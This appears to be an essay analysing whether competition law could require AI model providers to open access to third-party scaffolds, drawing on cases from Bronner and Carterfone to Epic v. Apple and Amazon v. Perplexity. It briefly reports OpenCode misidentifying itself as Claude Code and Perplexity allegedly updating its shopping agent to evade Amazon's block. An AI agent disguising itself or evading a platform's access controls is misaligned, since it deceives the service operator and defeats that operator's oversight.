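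In *Bronner* (1998), Oscar Bronner, who published a small Austrian daily, wanted a much larger competitor to carry it, for a fee, on its national home-delivery network. The Court held that the competitor could refuse unless the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from Bronner, had no objective justification, and concerned something indispensable to his business. Indispensable meant that there was "no actual or potential substitute" (quoted in Arnold & Porter, *The CJEU's Preliminary Ruling on Art. 102 TFEU in Alphabet and Google*, 2025). Bronner could use the post, shops and kiosks, even if they suited him less. He would also have had to show that a second delivery network would be unprofitable even for a newspaper group as large as his competitor, not just for a paper with his small circulation.

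*Android Auto* began in Italy, where Enel X runs more than 60 percent of electric car charging stations. In 2018 it launched JuicePass, an app for finding and booking them, and asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's screen. Google gave developers templates for connecting media and messaging apps, but had none for this kind of app. Google refused, first citing the lack of a template and later citing security and limited resources. Among navigation apps, only Google's Maps and Waze could use the screen. The Italian competition authority fined Google about €102 million.

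Google relied on *Bronner*, which requires that access be indispensable. Drivers could open JuicePass on their phones, and Google argued that they were using it more and more without Android Auto (Van Bael & Bellis, 2025). In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that access need not be indispensable where a dominant firm built its platform for outsiders to use as well. A refusal can then be abusive even if access would only make the outsider's app more attractive. The app's growth did not clear Google, though Arnold & Porter note that the Court would accept such growth as evidence that a refusal did no harm.

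The Court held that the lack of a template justifies a refusal only if the connection would compromise the security or integrity of the platform, or is technically impossible for some other reason. Otherwise the firm must build the template within a reasonable time, which depends on the technical difficulty, the staff available and outside constraints such as regulation. The firm may charge a fair fee and make a profit on it. Clifford Chance's *EU's Highest Court in Android Auto* (2025) describes this as a positive duty to create interoperability that does not yet exist, which is much more than the US Supreme Court was willing to impose in *Trinko*.

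The dispute then went back to the Italian Council of State, which confirmed the abuse in October 2025, seven years after Enel X first asked for access. Conventus Law's *The Administrative Court of Appeal has confirmed the AGCM's decision* reports that the Council found no objective justification but told the authority to recalculate the fine. The Council gave weight to the timing, because JuicePass was missing from car screens throughout 2020 and in early 2021, when electric car sales were growing strongly and the app needed to build a user base.

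### Could a scaffold maker do without the model?

Very few scaffold makers could train a frontier model of their own, so a loose reading of the second element in *MCI* would favour them. But AT&T's local network was a natural monopoly that nobody could sensibly have duplicated, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each built a frontier model and sell access to it. The claim looks weaker still under *Bronner*, since a court would ask whether the market can support a second model from a firm of the provider's own size, and the market already supports several.

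Scaffold makers have a better argument about switching. A scaffold can run without Claude, but it may lose its customers. Claude was the leading model for coding in late 2025, by Menlo Ventures' estimate, so many buyers probably expect a coding tool to offer it. Without Claude, a scaffold might be like Highlands after the joint ticket ended, still open but less attractive to people who wanted a choice. Most large companies use or test several models, which can support either side, because these companies have alternatives to any single model but also a reason to want a scaffold that can reach all of them.

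Open-weight models weaken the claim further, since no rival can cut off access to them. They may be worse than Claude, but the Court of Justice counted kiosks as an alternative to home delivery of newspapers even though they were worse. An American court would ask what is practical or reasonable, so it would be more open to evidence that users abandon a scaffold when it loses the best model. The evidence would have to be recent, because the ranking of models can change within months.

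A frontier model is probably not an essential facility under either *MCI* or *Bronner*, because at least three companies supply one. That could change if one provider pulled far ahead and stayed there, or if all the leading providers shut out the same scaffolds.

### Access opened first and closed later

*Aspen* and *Android Auto* offer a way around this problem, because in both cases the owner had already let others in. When Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to its API in August 2025, it gave up sales to a paying customer, as the ski company had. The openly commercial reason Anthropic's executives gave for cutting off Windsurf also resembles what the ski company told Highlands. But the cases differ in two important ways. Anthropic would dispute that it has a monopoly, which the ski company no longer did by the time it reached the Supreme Court. A model provider can also argue that a rival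 lab might use its model's outputs to train a competing model, a risk the ski company did not face.

The ban on subscription logins fits *Aspen* less well. Highlands could not buy lift tickets even at full price, while OpenCode's users can still buy Claude at the API price. OpenCode also got the flat rate by identifying itself as Claude Code, so Anthropic can say that it never agreed to the arrangement it ended. But the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the ski company's discounted three-mountain ticket kept its holders away from Highlands, because they had already paid for their week. A Claude subscriber has much the same reason not to pay per token in OpenCode.

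European law gives more weight to a history of openness. In draft guidelines from 2024, which Arnold & Porter quote, the Commission wrote that a restriction can be abusive when a dominant firm developed an input "for the declared purpose of sharing it widely" and later limited access. The Court of First Instance reasoned similarly in 2007 about Microsoft's server software. Microsoft had told other firms how to connect to its systems, then stopped once it was established in that market.

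Because providers build APIs for outsiders, a European court would probably apply *Android Auto* rather than *Bronner* to a dominant provider's API, and a scaffold maker would not have to prove that the model was indispensable. The treatment of subscriptions is less certain. Anthropic could argue that it designed them for its own applications and that the API remains open to everyone else, at the kind of fee the Court allows. OpenAI would find this harder to argue about ChatGPT accounts, since its "Sign in with ChatGPT" feature invites outside developers to connect to them.

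The security excuse in *Android Auto* applies to threats to the platform itself. It would cover a scaffold that exposed other customers' data or brought down the provider's servers. The Court did not have to consider an app that endangers somebody else but leaves the platform unharmed. A badly written scaffold might do this by letting a model delete files on a user's machine.

### The investment argument

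In *Trinko* the Supreme Court gave the main economic reasons against forced sharing. Firms build valuable infrastructure because they expect to profit from it, so a duty to share gives both the owner and its rivals less reason to build. Courts would have to set prices and other terms, which they do badly. Making competitors negotiate can also lead to collusion. For models, the concern is that a lab would earn less from its next model if it had to serve every rival on a judge's terms. A scaffold maker with guaranteed access to Claude would also have less reason to support a new model maker.

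The worry about courts has some basis in the earlier cases. In the St. Louis railway case, the Supreme Court could leave rates to the Interstate Commerce Commission, and in *MCI* the FCC had already ruled on which connections AT&T owed. No American regulator sets comparable access terms for models, so a judge would have little to start from. The lack of a regulator also makes the claim more important to scaffold makers. The *Trinko* Court could leave telephone companies' complaints to their regulators, but scaffold makers have no equivalent body.

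A provider that already sells an API has chosen to do business on its own price list, usage limits and terms of service. A court could therefore order it to treat the claimant like any other customer, roughly as the U.S. Supreme Court did in the St. Louis case, without having to work out a price. The Court of Justice took a similar view in *Android Auto*. In a passage that Arnold & Porter quote, it said that if a firm developed its platform for others to use, letting in one more "does not fundamentally alter the economic model" behind it.

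This reply works well for API access at the published price but much less well for subscriptions. A court that opened flat-rate plans to every scaffold would change the usage that their price is based on, and so would in effect set a new price. Equal treatment on the API also would not stop a provider from raising API prices for everyone while keeping its own scaffold cheap through the subscription. If a provider runs out of capacity, the exception that the Seventh Circuit mentioned for owners without enough space seems fair, as long as the provider also rations its own scaffold's users.

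A rule that penalises labs for closing access can also discourage them from opening it. A lab that never offered its newest model through an API would face only the *Bronner* test in Europe, which is harder for a complainant to meet, and in the United States it would have no course of dealing to break. For existing models, this incentive is probably small compared with the revenue from API sales. It might matter more when a lab is deciding whether to open something new, such as its subscription accounts, to other companies' scaffolds.

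## When firms said a restriction protected safety or quality, 1936 to 2023

A model provider with market power can still defend a restriction on scaffolds by showing that it protects users or keeps the service working. Makers of office machines, television equipment and telephones used this defence long before anyone sold access to a model. American and European authorities usually rejected it. They often accepted that the danger might be real, but they doubted that the firm had to shut out its competitors to deal with it.

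### Punched cards and salt

In the 1930s IBM leased machines that sorted and tabulated data from punched cards. A customer who ran another maker's cards through a machine could lose the lease. IBM sold three billion cards a year. Remington Rand, the only other company with comparable machines, had agreed to impose the same condition on its own customers.

IBM said that poor cards would damage its reputation. Its machines read the cards electrically, so a spot of carbon on a card could cause a serious, hard-to-trace error. In *International Business Machines Corp. v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that cards had to meet precise specifications but ruled against IBM, which did not dispute that other firms could make suitable cards. The federal government already made its own in large quantities and used them successfully in IBM's machines. The Court said that IBM could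 praise its own cards, warn customers about bad ones, or write its specifications into the lease. As far as the evidence showed, these measures would have protected its reputation just as well.

IBM let the government use its own cards in return for 15 percent more rent. This also casts doubt on IBM's motives, because the deal is odd if outside cards were a serious threat to its machines. IBM might have answered that the government was an unusually careful customer. A model provider that bans a third-party scaffold as dangerous on a flat-rate subscription but accepts it through the API, which anyone can pay to use, would find the difference harder to explain, because the higher price may cover the scaffold's costs but does not make it safer.

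The International Salt Company leased two patented machines to customers, who had to buy all the salt for them from the company. The Lixator dissolved rock salt into brine for industrial use, and the Saltomat put salt tablets into canned food. International Salt was responsible for repairs, and it said that impurities in other producers' salt interfered with the machines. Its own rock salt averaged 98.2 percent sodium chloride, while some competitors' salt was only 95 percent pure.

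In *International Salt Co. v. United States* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court was willing to assume that International Salt could require customers who leased its machines to use salt of that purity. But the leases required them to buy the company's own salt, and the company admitted that competitors at least sometimes offered salt just as good. The leases for its Lixator machine did let customers buy equally good salt elsewhere if it was cheaper and International Salt would not match the price. The Court thought this was too little, because competitors still had to undercut the company to have any hope of a sale. The clause also suggests that the company could tell when another producer's salt was good enough.

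A provider could often write a similar specification for scaffolds. If badly built scaffolds waste computing capacity, the provider could require all scaffolds to keep the beginning of their prompts unchanged between requests, so that the servers can reuse earlier work.

### Jerrold's temporary excuse

Nobody can write specifications until they know what to specify. Jerrold Electronics, a Pennsylvania company, pioneered community antenna systems, the forerunners of cable television. A town with poor reception would put up one antenna on a nearby hill and run cables to people's homes. From May 1951 to March 1954, Jerrold sold its equipment only as a complete set, and only with a contract for its own engineers to supervise installation and maintenance.

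Jerrold feared that a wave of badly installed systems would ruin its reputation and perhaps the whole industry. Its equipment was still unstable, and the company had tried it in only two towns. Hundreds of people wanted to set up systems. Most had no technical background, and some had already got poor results with Jerrold's simpler equipment. Many could not afford to pay Jerrold unless the system worked.

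In *United States v. Jerrold Electronics Corporation* (1960), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania decided that Jerrold's requirement that equipment buyers also take its service contracts was lawful when it began. The government agreed that the contracts were reasonable and objected only to their being compulsory. But the court thought that many customers would have skipped an optional service to save money, and that Jerrold, which had put nearly everything into this business, might not have survived if their systems had failed. Publishing specifications instead was impractical because nobody yet knew enough and the equipment kept changing.

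As more systems succeeded, first in the East and later elsewhere, these reasons grew weaker. Jerrold had to prove that they held for the whole period and could not, so the court found that the tie had become illegal at some point but did not name a date. A provider that restricts scaffolds because agents are new and unpredictable has a similar argument, and should expect it to hold for only a limited time.

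Jerrold's contracts also prohibited any additional equipment that, in Jerrold's opinion, would impair the system. The court upheld this veto because Jerrold had knowingly let many customers use other makers' equipment, and nobody could point to a clear case of the clause stopping a customer from doing so. It also thought fixed specifications would probably have been more restrictive than case-by-case approval in such a young industry. It struck down a separate clause that made customers buy the equipment for extra channels from Jerrold, because the veto already gave Jerrold enough protection. OpenAI's approval rule for intermediaries resembles the veto, so by the same reasoning its legality would depend largely on which intermediaries OpenAI actually rejects.

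Jerrold also complained that it had invested heavily in the equipment at the antenna site, but most of the profit lay in the amplifiers along the cable. Competitors were selling amplifiers to customers who relied on Jerrold's superior antenna equipment. The court sympathised, but said that Jerrold could charge more for the antenna equipment. Similarly, a provider whose subscriptions are too cheap for heavy use can raise the price or tighten the limits for every subscriber, including those who use its own scaffold.

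### Hilti's nails

Hilti, Europe's largest producer of nail guns, made guns that drive nails with small explosive cartridges held in plastic strips. It had patents on the strips and between 70 and 80 percent of the market for nails that fitted its guns. It refused to sell strips to some customers unless they also bought its nails, cut discounts for others who bought strips alone, and refused to honour guarantees on guns that had fired other makers' nails. In 1987 the European Commission fined it six million ECU, the euro's predecessor.

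Hilti said the nails of two British competitors, Eurofix and Bauco, were unfit for its guns. It submitted laboratory reports on corrosion and brittleness, along with legal opinions that it might be liable for accidents.

In *Hilti AG v Commission of the European Communities* (1991), the European Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld the fine without deciding whether the nails were dangerous. British law already penalised the sale of dangerous products, but Hilti had never asked the British authorities for a ruling. Hilti said that official action would have hurt its competitors more than the tie did. The court was not persuaded, because if the authorities had agreed with Hilti, a ban would not have infringed any legitimate right of its competitors, and if they had disagreed, Hilti would have found it hard to keep calling the nails dangerous. The court held that a dominant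 firm may not take it upon itself to eliminate products that it regards, "rightly or wrongly", as dangerous. Hilti lost its appeal in 1994.

The Commission had also pointed to conduct that did not fit a concern for users. Hilti had not warned users about the nails or contacted the two companies, and it had told its salesmen not to put criticism of competitors' nails in writing. The nails raised no safety concern in many uses, as Hilti partly conceded.

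The court's reasoning depends on an authority being able to judge the product. A provider that discovers a dangerous scaffold may have no comparable authority to call, or none that could test the scaffold and order it off the market within days. That would be a good reason to let the provider act first. The provider could still tell the scaffold's maker and users what is wrong, which Hilti did not do.

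### Attachments to the telephone network

AT&T prohibited customers from attaching anything to their telephones that the telephone company had not supplied, and could disconnect anyone who did. The rule was part of its tariff, the prices and terms it filed with the FCC. It covered the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped onto a telephone so that people nearby could not overhear the conversation. More than 125,000 had gone into use since 1921.

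AT&T argued that the Hush-A-Phone cup distorted speech. According to the online history *History of Computer Communications*, the company said at hearings in 1950 that anyone in the country might get a call from someone using the cup, and would then not get the service they had paid for. The FCC agreed four years after the last oral argument, though it also found that the cup did no physical harm to the telephone companies' facilities.

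In *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956), the D.C. Circuit overturned the FCC's decision. The cup affected only the two people on the call, and AT&T accepted that cupping a hand around the mouthpiece muffled the caller's voice just as much. The court held that customers may use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". It also said the procedure seemed unfair, because AT&T could sell its own equipment until the FCC stopped it, while an outsider needed the FCC's permission first.

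#### The Carterfone

The FCC then told AT&T to allow the Hush-A-Phone and any other harmless device. AT&T still prohibited the Carterfone, which passed speech between a two-way radio and a telephone handset placed in its cradle. Its inventor, Thomas Carter, sold about 3,500 of them between 1959 and 1966.

This time AT&T argued that it needed absolute control over every part of the network because it was responsible for making the network function. It said outside equipment would divide that responsibility. It also said such equipment would slow down improvements, because the makers would resist any change that made their products obsolete.

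In *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), the FCC found that the Carterfone did no harm and struck down AT&T's entire ban on connecting outside devices to its network. It held that the ban was unreasonable because it covered harmless and harmful devices alike, and discriminatory because AT&T allowed its own connecting equipment. The FCC considered it irrelevant whether AT&T knew the Carterfone was harmless, because the ban applied regardless of a device's effect. AT&T could still set reasonable technical standards and block devices that actually caused harm. It could also revise the standards if it improved the network, and owners would then have to adapt older devices or stop using them. The Supreme Court of California later took the decision to mean that a ban requires actual or at least probable harm, not a mere possibility of it.

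#### The protective connecting device

In November 1968 AT&T filed new terms that let customers connect almost any equipment of their own, but electrical connections had to go through a protective device that AT&T supplied. Customers also could not replace the telephone itself. In *American Telephone and Telegraph Co. "Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1968), the FCC let these terms take effect without approving them, reasoning that *Carterfone* had dealt with additions to the network, not replacements for parts of it. Commissioner Nicholas Johnson dissented, warning that reformers often win a public victory and then lose it in the details of implementation. According to History of Computer Communications, the head of the FCC bureau in charge later testified that AT&T had gone well beyond what *Carterfone* required.

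Johnson's worry was partly justified. The protective device often cost customers more than they saved by buying equipment from an independent supplier, according to the Cato Institute's *Deregulating Telecommunications*. History of Computer Communications' *CPE Certification and Computer Inquiry II* reports that the device came in nearly a hundred versions by 1974 and that 160,000 units were in use by July 1978.

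The evidence of harm was disputed. In April 1973 a group of state regulators, using data from AT&T, published a study of 1,523 problems with customers' own equipment and concluded that this equipment had made telephone service worse. Five weeks later the FCC reported that the data showed no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own. The states had counted problems with outside equipment, but that count is weak evidence against it unless AT&T's equipment caused fewer. A model provider that cites accidents with third-party scaffolds would likewise need to compare them with accidents involving its own scaffolds.

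But AT&T's concern had some basis. The Phonemate Corporation wanted to connect an answering machine without the protective device, and the FCC assumed that a four-battery product could not hurt the network. According to *History of Computer Communications*, the machine had a design fault that could cause harm in some conditions.

#### Registration

In October 1975 the FCC decided that customers could connect equipment directly to the telephone network if it met the agency's technical criteria. The programme's procedures and specifications came to 112 pages. Equipment outside the programme still needed AT&T's protective device. State regulators challenged the programme, but the Fourth Circuit upheld it in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977). AT&T now had to certify its own products too.

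Registration protected the network without leaving AT&T in control of its competitors' access to it, but it was slow. According to the Cato Institute, some important classes of equipment still had no standards after the programme began, so their makers still depended on AT&T's device.

Litton Systems, which sold competing equipment, sued AT&T over the protective device. In *Litton Systems Inc v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company*, it argued that AT&T had opposed certification in bad faith. A jury awarded Litton more than $90 million, which American antitrust law triples, and the appeals court upheld the award in 1983. A model provider would invite a similar dispute if it made every third-party scaffold connect through a component only the provider could supply, when a published standard would have done the same job.

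### Engineers who would not compete on price

The U.S. Supreme Court is even less receptive to a safety defence when competitors have agreed on the restriction. The National Society of Professional Engineers prohibited its members from competing on price, so they could not discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The Society said price competition would lead to cheap, careless designs and endanger the public.

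In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence of the society's ban on competitive bidding, without deciding whether such bidding endangered the public. It reasoned that Congress had chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act, so competitors could not excuse an agreement by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. The Court also noted that the ban covered simple projects as well as complicated ones, and experienced clients as well as novices. It left room for professional rules that help competition work.

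If model providers jointly blocked certain scaffolds on the grounds that competition encourages carelessness, their justification would directly conflict with this ruling. They would have a better case if they agreed on a technical test that any scaffold could take, and each provider still decided for itself which scaffolds to admit.

### Apple's App Store

Apple succeeded with a security defence in *Epic Games v. Apple*. Apple let iPhone users install apps only from its App Store and required developers to use its payment system for in-app digital purchases, usually for a 30 percent commission. In August 2020, Epic Games added its own payment option to its game *Fortnite*. Apple removed the game, and Epic sued.

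Apple said that an open iPhone would expose users to malicious software, fraud and loss of privacy. It used automatic scans and human reviewers to check apps before they reached the store.

In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld a trial judge's ruling for Apple on the federal antitrust claims. It accepted security and privacy as competitive benefits because they distinguished the iPhone from Android phones, which were more open. Apple avoided the engineers' problem because it said it used security to compete, whereas the engineers had wanted to protect the public from competition.

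Epic proposed that Apple adopt the system it already used on Mac computers, which let users install programs from outside Apple's store after Apple had scanned them. The court held that Epic had not shown this would work virtually as well without significantly higher costs. The Mac system did not include human review, which could catch deceptive apps that an automatic scan would miss.

The Ninth Circuit also adopted the D.C. Circuit's exception for platform software, so it did not treat Apple's tie between app distribution and payments as automatically illegal. Apple lost on one point because its rule against developers telling users about other ways to pay violated California's unfair competition law.

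### Why a few defences succeeded

IBM, International Salt and Hilti lost largely because they excluded products based on who made them, when they could have required a certain quality or left the judgement to a public authority. Whether the danger was real rarely decided these cases. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted IBM's specifications, and the European court never decided whether the nails in Hilti's case were safe.

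Apple shut out every competing app store, but it let in outside developers' apps that passed its review, including many that competed with its own. The closest equivalent among model providers would be one that reviews third-party scaffolds and admits those that pass. *Epic v. Apple* gives much less support to a provider that allows only its own scaffold.

Jerrold had seen customers fail when they installed equipment without help, which supported its claim. Experience contradicted IBM's claim, because the government's cards worked. Courts also compared a firm's stated fear with its other conduct. Hilti warned nobody about the nails, and Kodak said it worried about bad repairs but let customers do their own.

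The burden of proof also explains some of the difference. Jerrold had to prove that its reasons still applied, and Hilti had to justify its own conduct, but in the Ninth Circuit, Epic had to prove that a less restrictive alternative would work. Apple might have lost if it had needed to prove the Mac system inadequate, so the decision is weak evidence that closed distribution is necessary for security.

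### How an AI agent differs from a nail or a handset

The Hush-A-Phone could spoil a conversation between two people, but an agent with internet access can harm people unconnected to its user, for example by sending them fraudulent messages or breaking into their computers. A provider could therefore show "public detriment" more easily than AT&T could, at least for scaffolds that let a model act without supervision.

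A specification for an agent is also harder to write than one for the thickness of a punched card or for an electrical signal, which the FCC's engineers could measure. An agent's behaviour depends on the model, the scaffold, the tools and the task, and a software update can change most of these overnight. A scaffold that passes a test with one model may fail with the next. Providers are therefore in something like Jerrold's position in 1951, which supports case-by-case approval for a while. But some requirements are already easy to state, such as requiring the scaffold to ask the user before it deletes files.

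Scaffolds can also identify themselves falsely, as OpenCode did when it presented itself as Claude Code. Criminals can write their own scaffolds, so a provider has to plan for hostile developers as well as careless ones, as Apple did. But a ban on third-party scaffolds mostly affects developers who identify their software honestly. It does little to stop criminals who are willing to lie about theirs, and they can also try to misuse the provider's own scaffold.

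In one respect, model providers have less need than the older firms did to restrict what customers use with their products. A provider can refuse a dangerous request or close the account whichever scaffold the user has chosen, whereas Hilti could not watch its customers fire nails. The safety argument for restricting scaffolds is therefore strongest where the harm depends on what happens on the user's machine between requests.

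## Platforms close their interfaces to outside software, 2012 to 2025

Facebook, Twitter and Reddit grew with the help of outside developers, who built apps with the companies' free APIs. All three later shut some of those developers out. These disputes resemble the one over scaffolds more closely than the telephone cases do, because an online service can disable another firm's software overnight, without filing a tariff or attending a hearing.

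### Facebook and Vine

On 24 January 2013, Twitter launched Vine, an app for six-second videos. The same day, Facebook cut off the API access that let new Vine users find their friends. Justin Osofsky, a Facebook executive, had written in an internal email that he would cut off access unless anyone objected, and said a press response was ready. Mark Zuckerberg replied, "Yup, go for it." The next day, Facebook published a rule that developers needed its permission to promote any product that copied one of its core functions, or to send user data to such a product.

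Osofsky's public explanation was that a few apps took data from Facebook and gave its users little in return. This complaint may have been sincere. Twitter had itself stopped Instagram from looking up Twitter friends in July 2012, three months after Facebook agreed to buy Instagram. But nobody in the email exchange complained about how Vine handled data, and Instagram added short videos of its own in June 2013. The evidence of a competitive motive is strong, but there is weaker evidence of harm, because Vine was the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States by April 2013.

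A British parliamentary committee made the emails public in December 2018, and Facebook dropped the rule that month. By then Twitter had closed Vine, and the usual four-year limit for American antitrust damages claims had passed.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, sued Facebook in December 2020, as did a group of states. They accused it of protecting a monopoly in "personal social networking" by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. *Facebook Rulings Are a Setback for Antitrust Regulators but May Spur Amendments* (Sunshine, Lent and colleagues, 2021) explains that the plaintiffs also challenged Facebook's policies against interoperability with apps it considered threats. Facebook (2021) replied that it had only kept competitors from making unrestricted use of its platform.

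In June 2021, Judge James Boasberg dismissed the FTC's complaint in *Federal Trade Commission v. Facebook, Inc.* but let the agency file a new one. He saw nothing unlawful in a general policy of refusing API access to competitors, as one would expect after *Trinko*. Cutting off a particular competitor might have been illegal, but all the cut-offs dated from 2013, seven years before the suit, which was too long ago for the FTC to get an injunction.

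The FTC's new complaint survived, but in November 2024 Boasberg (2024) rejected its interoperability claim without a trial in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. (Facebook had renamed itself Meta in 2021.) CCIA (2024), a technology trade group, said the claim concerned access for developers who agreed not to compete with Meta's core services. Anthropic's ban on using Claude to build competing products is a similar condition. The D.C. Circuit had already upheld the dismissal of the states' suit in 2023, in part because Facebook's rule left developers free to build what they liked for other services.

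The rest of the FTC's case went to trial, and Meta won in November 2025. The judge found that Meta competes with YouTube and TikTok and has no monopoly, according to Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026). He considered only whether Meta has monopoly power today. Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025) quotes his opinion, which said that past monopoly power did not settle whether Meta "continues to hold such power now".

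The FTC appealed in January 2026. In May it argued that the judge should have assessed the market as it was when the agency sued, not as it was at trial (Law360, *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). The D.C. Circuit had not scheduled oral argument when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Meta on 27 August. In announcing the appeal, the FTC objected only to the purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, so even a complete victory might not help developers.

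If the courts apply the same reasoning to model providers, the FTC will have to challenge a scaffold restriction while it is in force or about to return. A provider could then defeat a slow case by lifting the restriction after the excluded scaffolds have lost their users.

### Twitter's cap and its ban

Twitter had no iPhone app of its own until it bought Tweetie in April 2010. Its users relied on clients (apps for reading and writing tweets) from outside developers. In March 2011 Twitter told developers to stop building clients that copied its own. In August 2012 it began requiring new clients to get its permission to go beyond 100,000 users, and it limited clients that were already larger to twice their current size.

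Twitter's cap on how many users an outside client could have fits a commercial motive better than its stated aim of giving people a consistent experience. The cap restricted popular clients however well they worked. Twitter earned its money from advertising, which it could place more easily in its own apps, and it exempted those apps from the cap. Tapbots charged $20 for the Mac version of its client Tweetbot, partly because the cap limited how many copies it could sell.

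On 12 January 2023, less than three months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, Tweetbot, Twitterrific and several other clients stopped working without warning. The Information reported on internal messages in which an employee called the suspensions intentional. Five days later Twitter announced that it was enforcing "long-standing API rules", but did not say which. On 19 January it added a ban on using its API to create "a substitute or similar service or product" to its own apps.

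Twitter wrote a new rule a week after it cut off the clients, which weakens its justification, because a company that already had a suitable rule could have quoted it and would have had less need to write another. Twitter also never identified any harm the clients had done, so nobody can check whether removing them solved a problem. Twitterrific's makers withdrew their app, which was older than Twitter's own, and Tapbots moved to a client for Mastodon, a competing network.

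### Reddit's price for Apollo

In 2023 Reddit began charging outside apps for its API, at a price that most of the popular ones could not pay. On 31 May Christian Selig, the developer of Apollo, an iPhone app for reading Reddit, published the price he had been quoted, which was $12,000 for 50 million requests. Apollo had made seven billion requests in the previous month, so it would owe about $1.7 million a month, or $20 million a year.

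An average Apollo user made 344 requests a day, which would cost Selig roughly $2.50 a month. He estimated that Reddit earned only about 12 cents a month from each of its own users. The charges would begin on 1 July, and many of his customers had already paid for a year's subscription. He closed Apollo on 30 June.

Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, said the company could no longer subsidise commercial apps and that AI companies should not get its data for free. Both reasons had some basis. Reddit was losing money, and it paid to serve Apollo users, who saw none of its advertising. A few apps, such as Relay and Narwhal, survived by charging subscriptions.

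The amount Reddit charged is harder to defend. According to Selig, Reddit's staff said the price reflected the opportunity cost of Apollo's users (the revenue Reddit could have earned from them) as well as the cost of serving them. A model provider that moves third-party scaffolds from a subscription to API prices faces the same question about what its price covers. The short notice also suggests that Reddit did not much care whether the apps survived.

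Huffman's point about AI explains why Reddit would charge for bulk copying, but not why an app that shows posts to human readers should pay the same rate. Reddit was able to distinguish between the two, since it exempted several non-commercial accessibility apps around the time of a protest in which thousands of forums closed temporarily. The new terms helped Reddit sell its data, and in early 2024 it signed a licence with Google reportedly worth $60 million a year. But Reddit still alleged unlicensed copying, suing Anthropic in June 2025 and Perplexity that October.

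### Apple and Beeper Mini

Apple never offered outside developers an interface to iMessage, its encrypted messaging service. Messages between iPhones and Android phones were sent as ordinary text messages, without that encryption. Beeper Mini, which a small American company launched on 5 December 2023 for $2 a month, let Android users send and receive iMessages. It relied on a high-school student's reconstruction of how iPhones register with Apple's servers.

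Apple blocked Beeper Mini within three days of its launch. It said Beeper's method used fake credentials and exposed users to spam, phishing and leaks of metadata, such as who contacts whom. Beeper found several workarounds, but Apple blocked those too, and Beeper stopped looking for new ones before Christmas.

Apple's security argument deserves more weight than any reason Twitter gave. If a method lets an Android phone pass as an Apple device, spammers can use it too, and Apple had no agreement with Beeper about how to handle abuse. But Beeper Mini also encrypted conversations that would otherwise have been sent as unencrypted text messages. Beeper offered to let an outside security firm inspect its code, and to label its messages so that Apple could filter them. Apple accepted neither offer. Phishing over iMessage continued after the block, because criminals can also send it from genuine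 Apple accounts.

Apple had a commercial reason too. In a 2013 email disclosed in Epic's lawsuit, its software chief, Craig Federighi, wrote that an Android version of iMessage would remove an obstacle to iPhone families buying their children Android phones. The email is good evidence of why Apple made no such version, but weaker evidence of why it blocked a client with fake credentials ten years later. Apple may have acted then for either reason or both. OpenCode's false labels put Anthropic in a similar position in 2026. The deception gives the provider a real reason to act against the client, but does not explain why the provider offers no honest way to connect on the same terms.

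### Computer-access law as a second tool

A platform can also treat access by outside software as trespass. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1984 federal anti-hacking law, covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. A company can sue if it has lost at least $5,000 in a year. Such a claim has a large advantage for the platform over an antitrust dispute, because the court does not have to define a market and the platform's motive hardly matters.

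In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held Power liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act even though Facebook's users had agreed to what it did. Power ran a site that displayed a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. It continued to have promotional messages sent through Facebook after Facebook told it in writing to stop.

#### hiQ v. LinkedIn

hiQ Labs copied public LinkedIn profiles and used them to predict which employees might leave their jobs. In May 2017 LinkedIn demanded that it stop, citing the same law and its members' privacy. hiQ sued and won a preliminary injunction that August, which kept the profiles available while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction in 2019 and again in 2022, after the U.S. Supreme Court had told it to reconsider. It reasoned that a person probably needs no authorisation to view a page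 that anyone can open without a password.

LinkedIn's own conduct weakened its privacy argument. Its employees had attended hiQ's conferences since 2015, so it already knew about the business when it objected, around the time it was preparing a competing product. LinkedIn also sold recruiters a tool for following changes to people's profiles, and advertised that those people would not know.

LinkedIn nevertheless won in the end. In November 2022 the trial court ruled that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by copying profiles and using fake accounts. The next month hiQ, whose business had already collapsed, accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on copying.

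#### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that it would not allow such agents in its store. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegations that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update to evade it within 24 hours. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop concealing its agent and cited risks to customers' private data. Amazon sued in November and obtained a preliminary injunction in March 2026, which the Ninth Circuit soon put on hold.

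On 4 August the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, explained that Comet's assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court therefore held that the user accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool, and that Perplexity probably does not. *hiQ* could not have settled the point because Comet entered password-protected accounts.

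The judges were also reluctant to extend a criminal statute, because under Amazon's interpretation ordinary shoppers might be guilty of helping Perplexity break into Amazon. But the court limited its decision to the facts before it and left open whether a company could control an agent enough to be the one gaining access.

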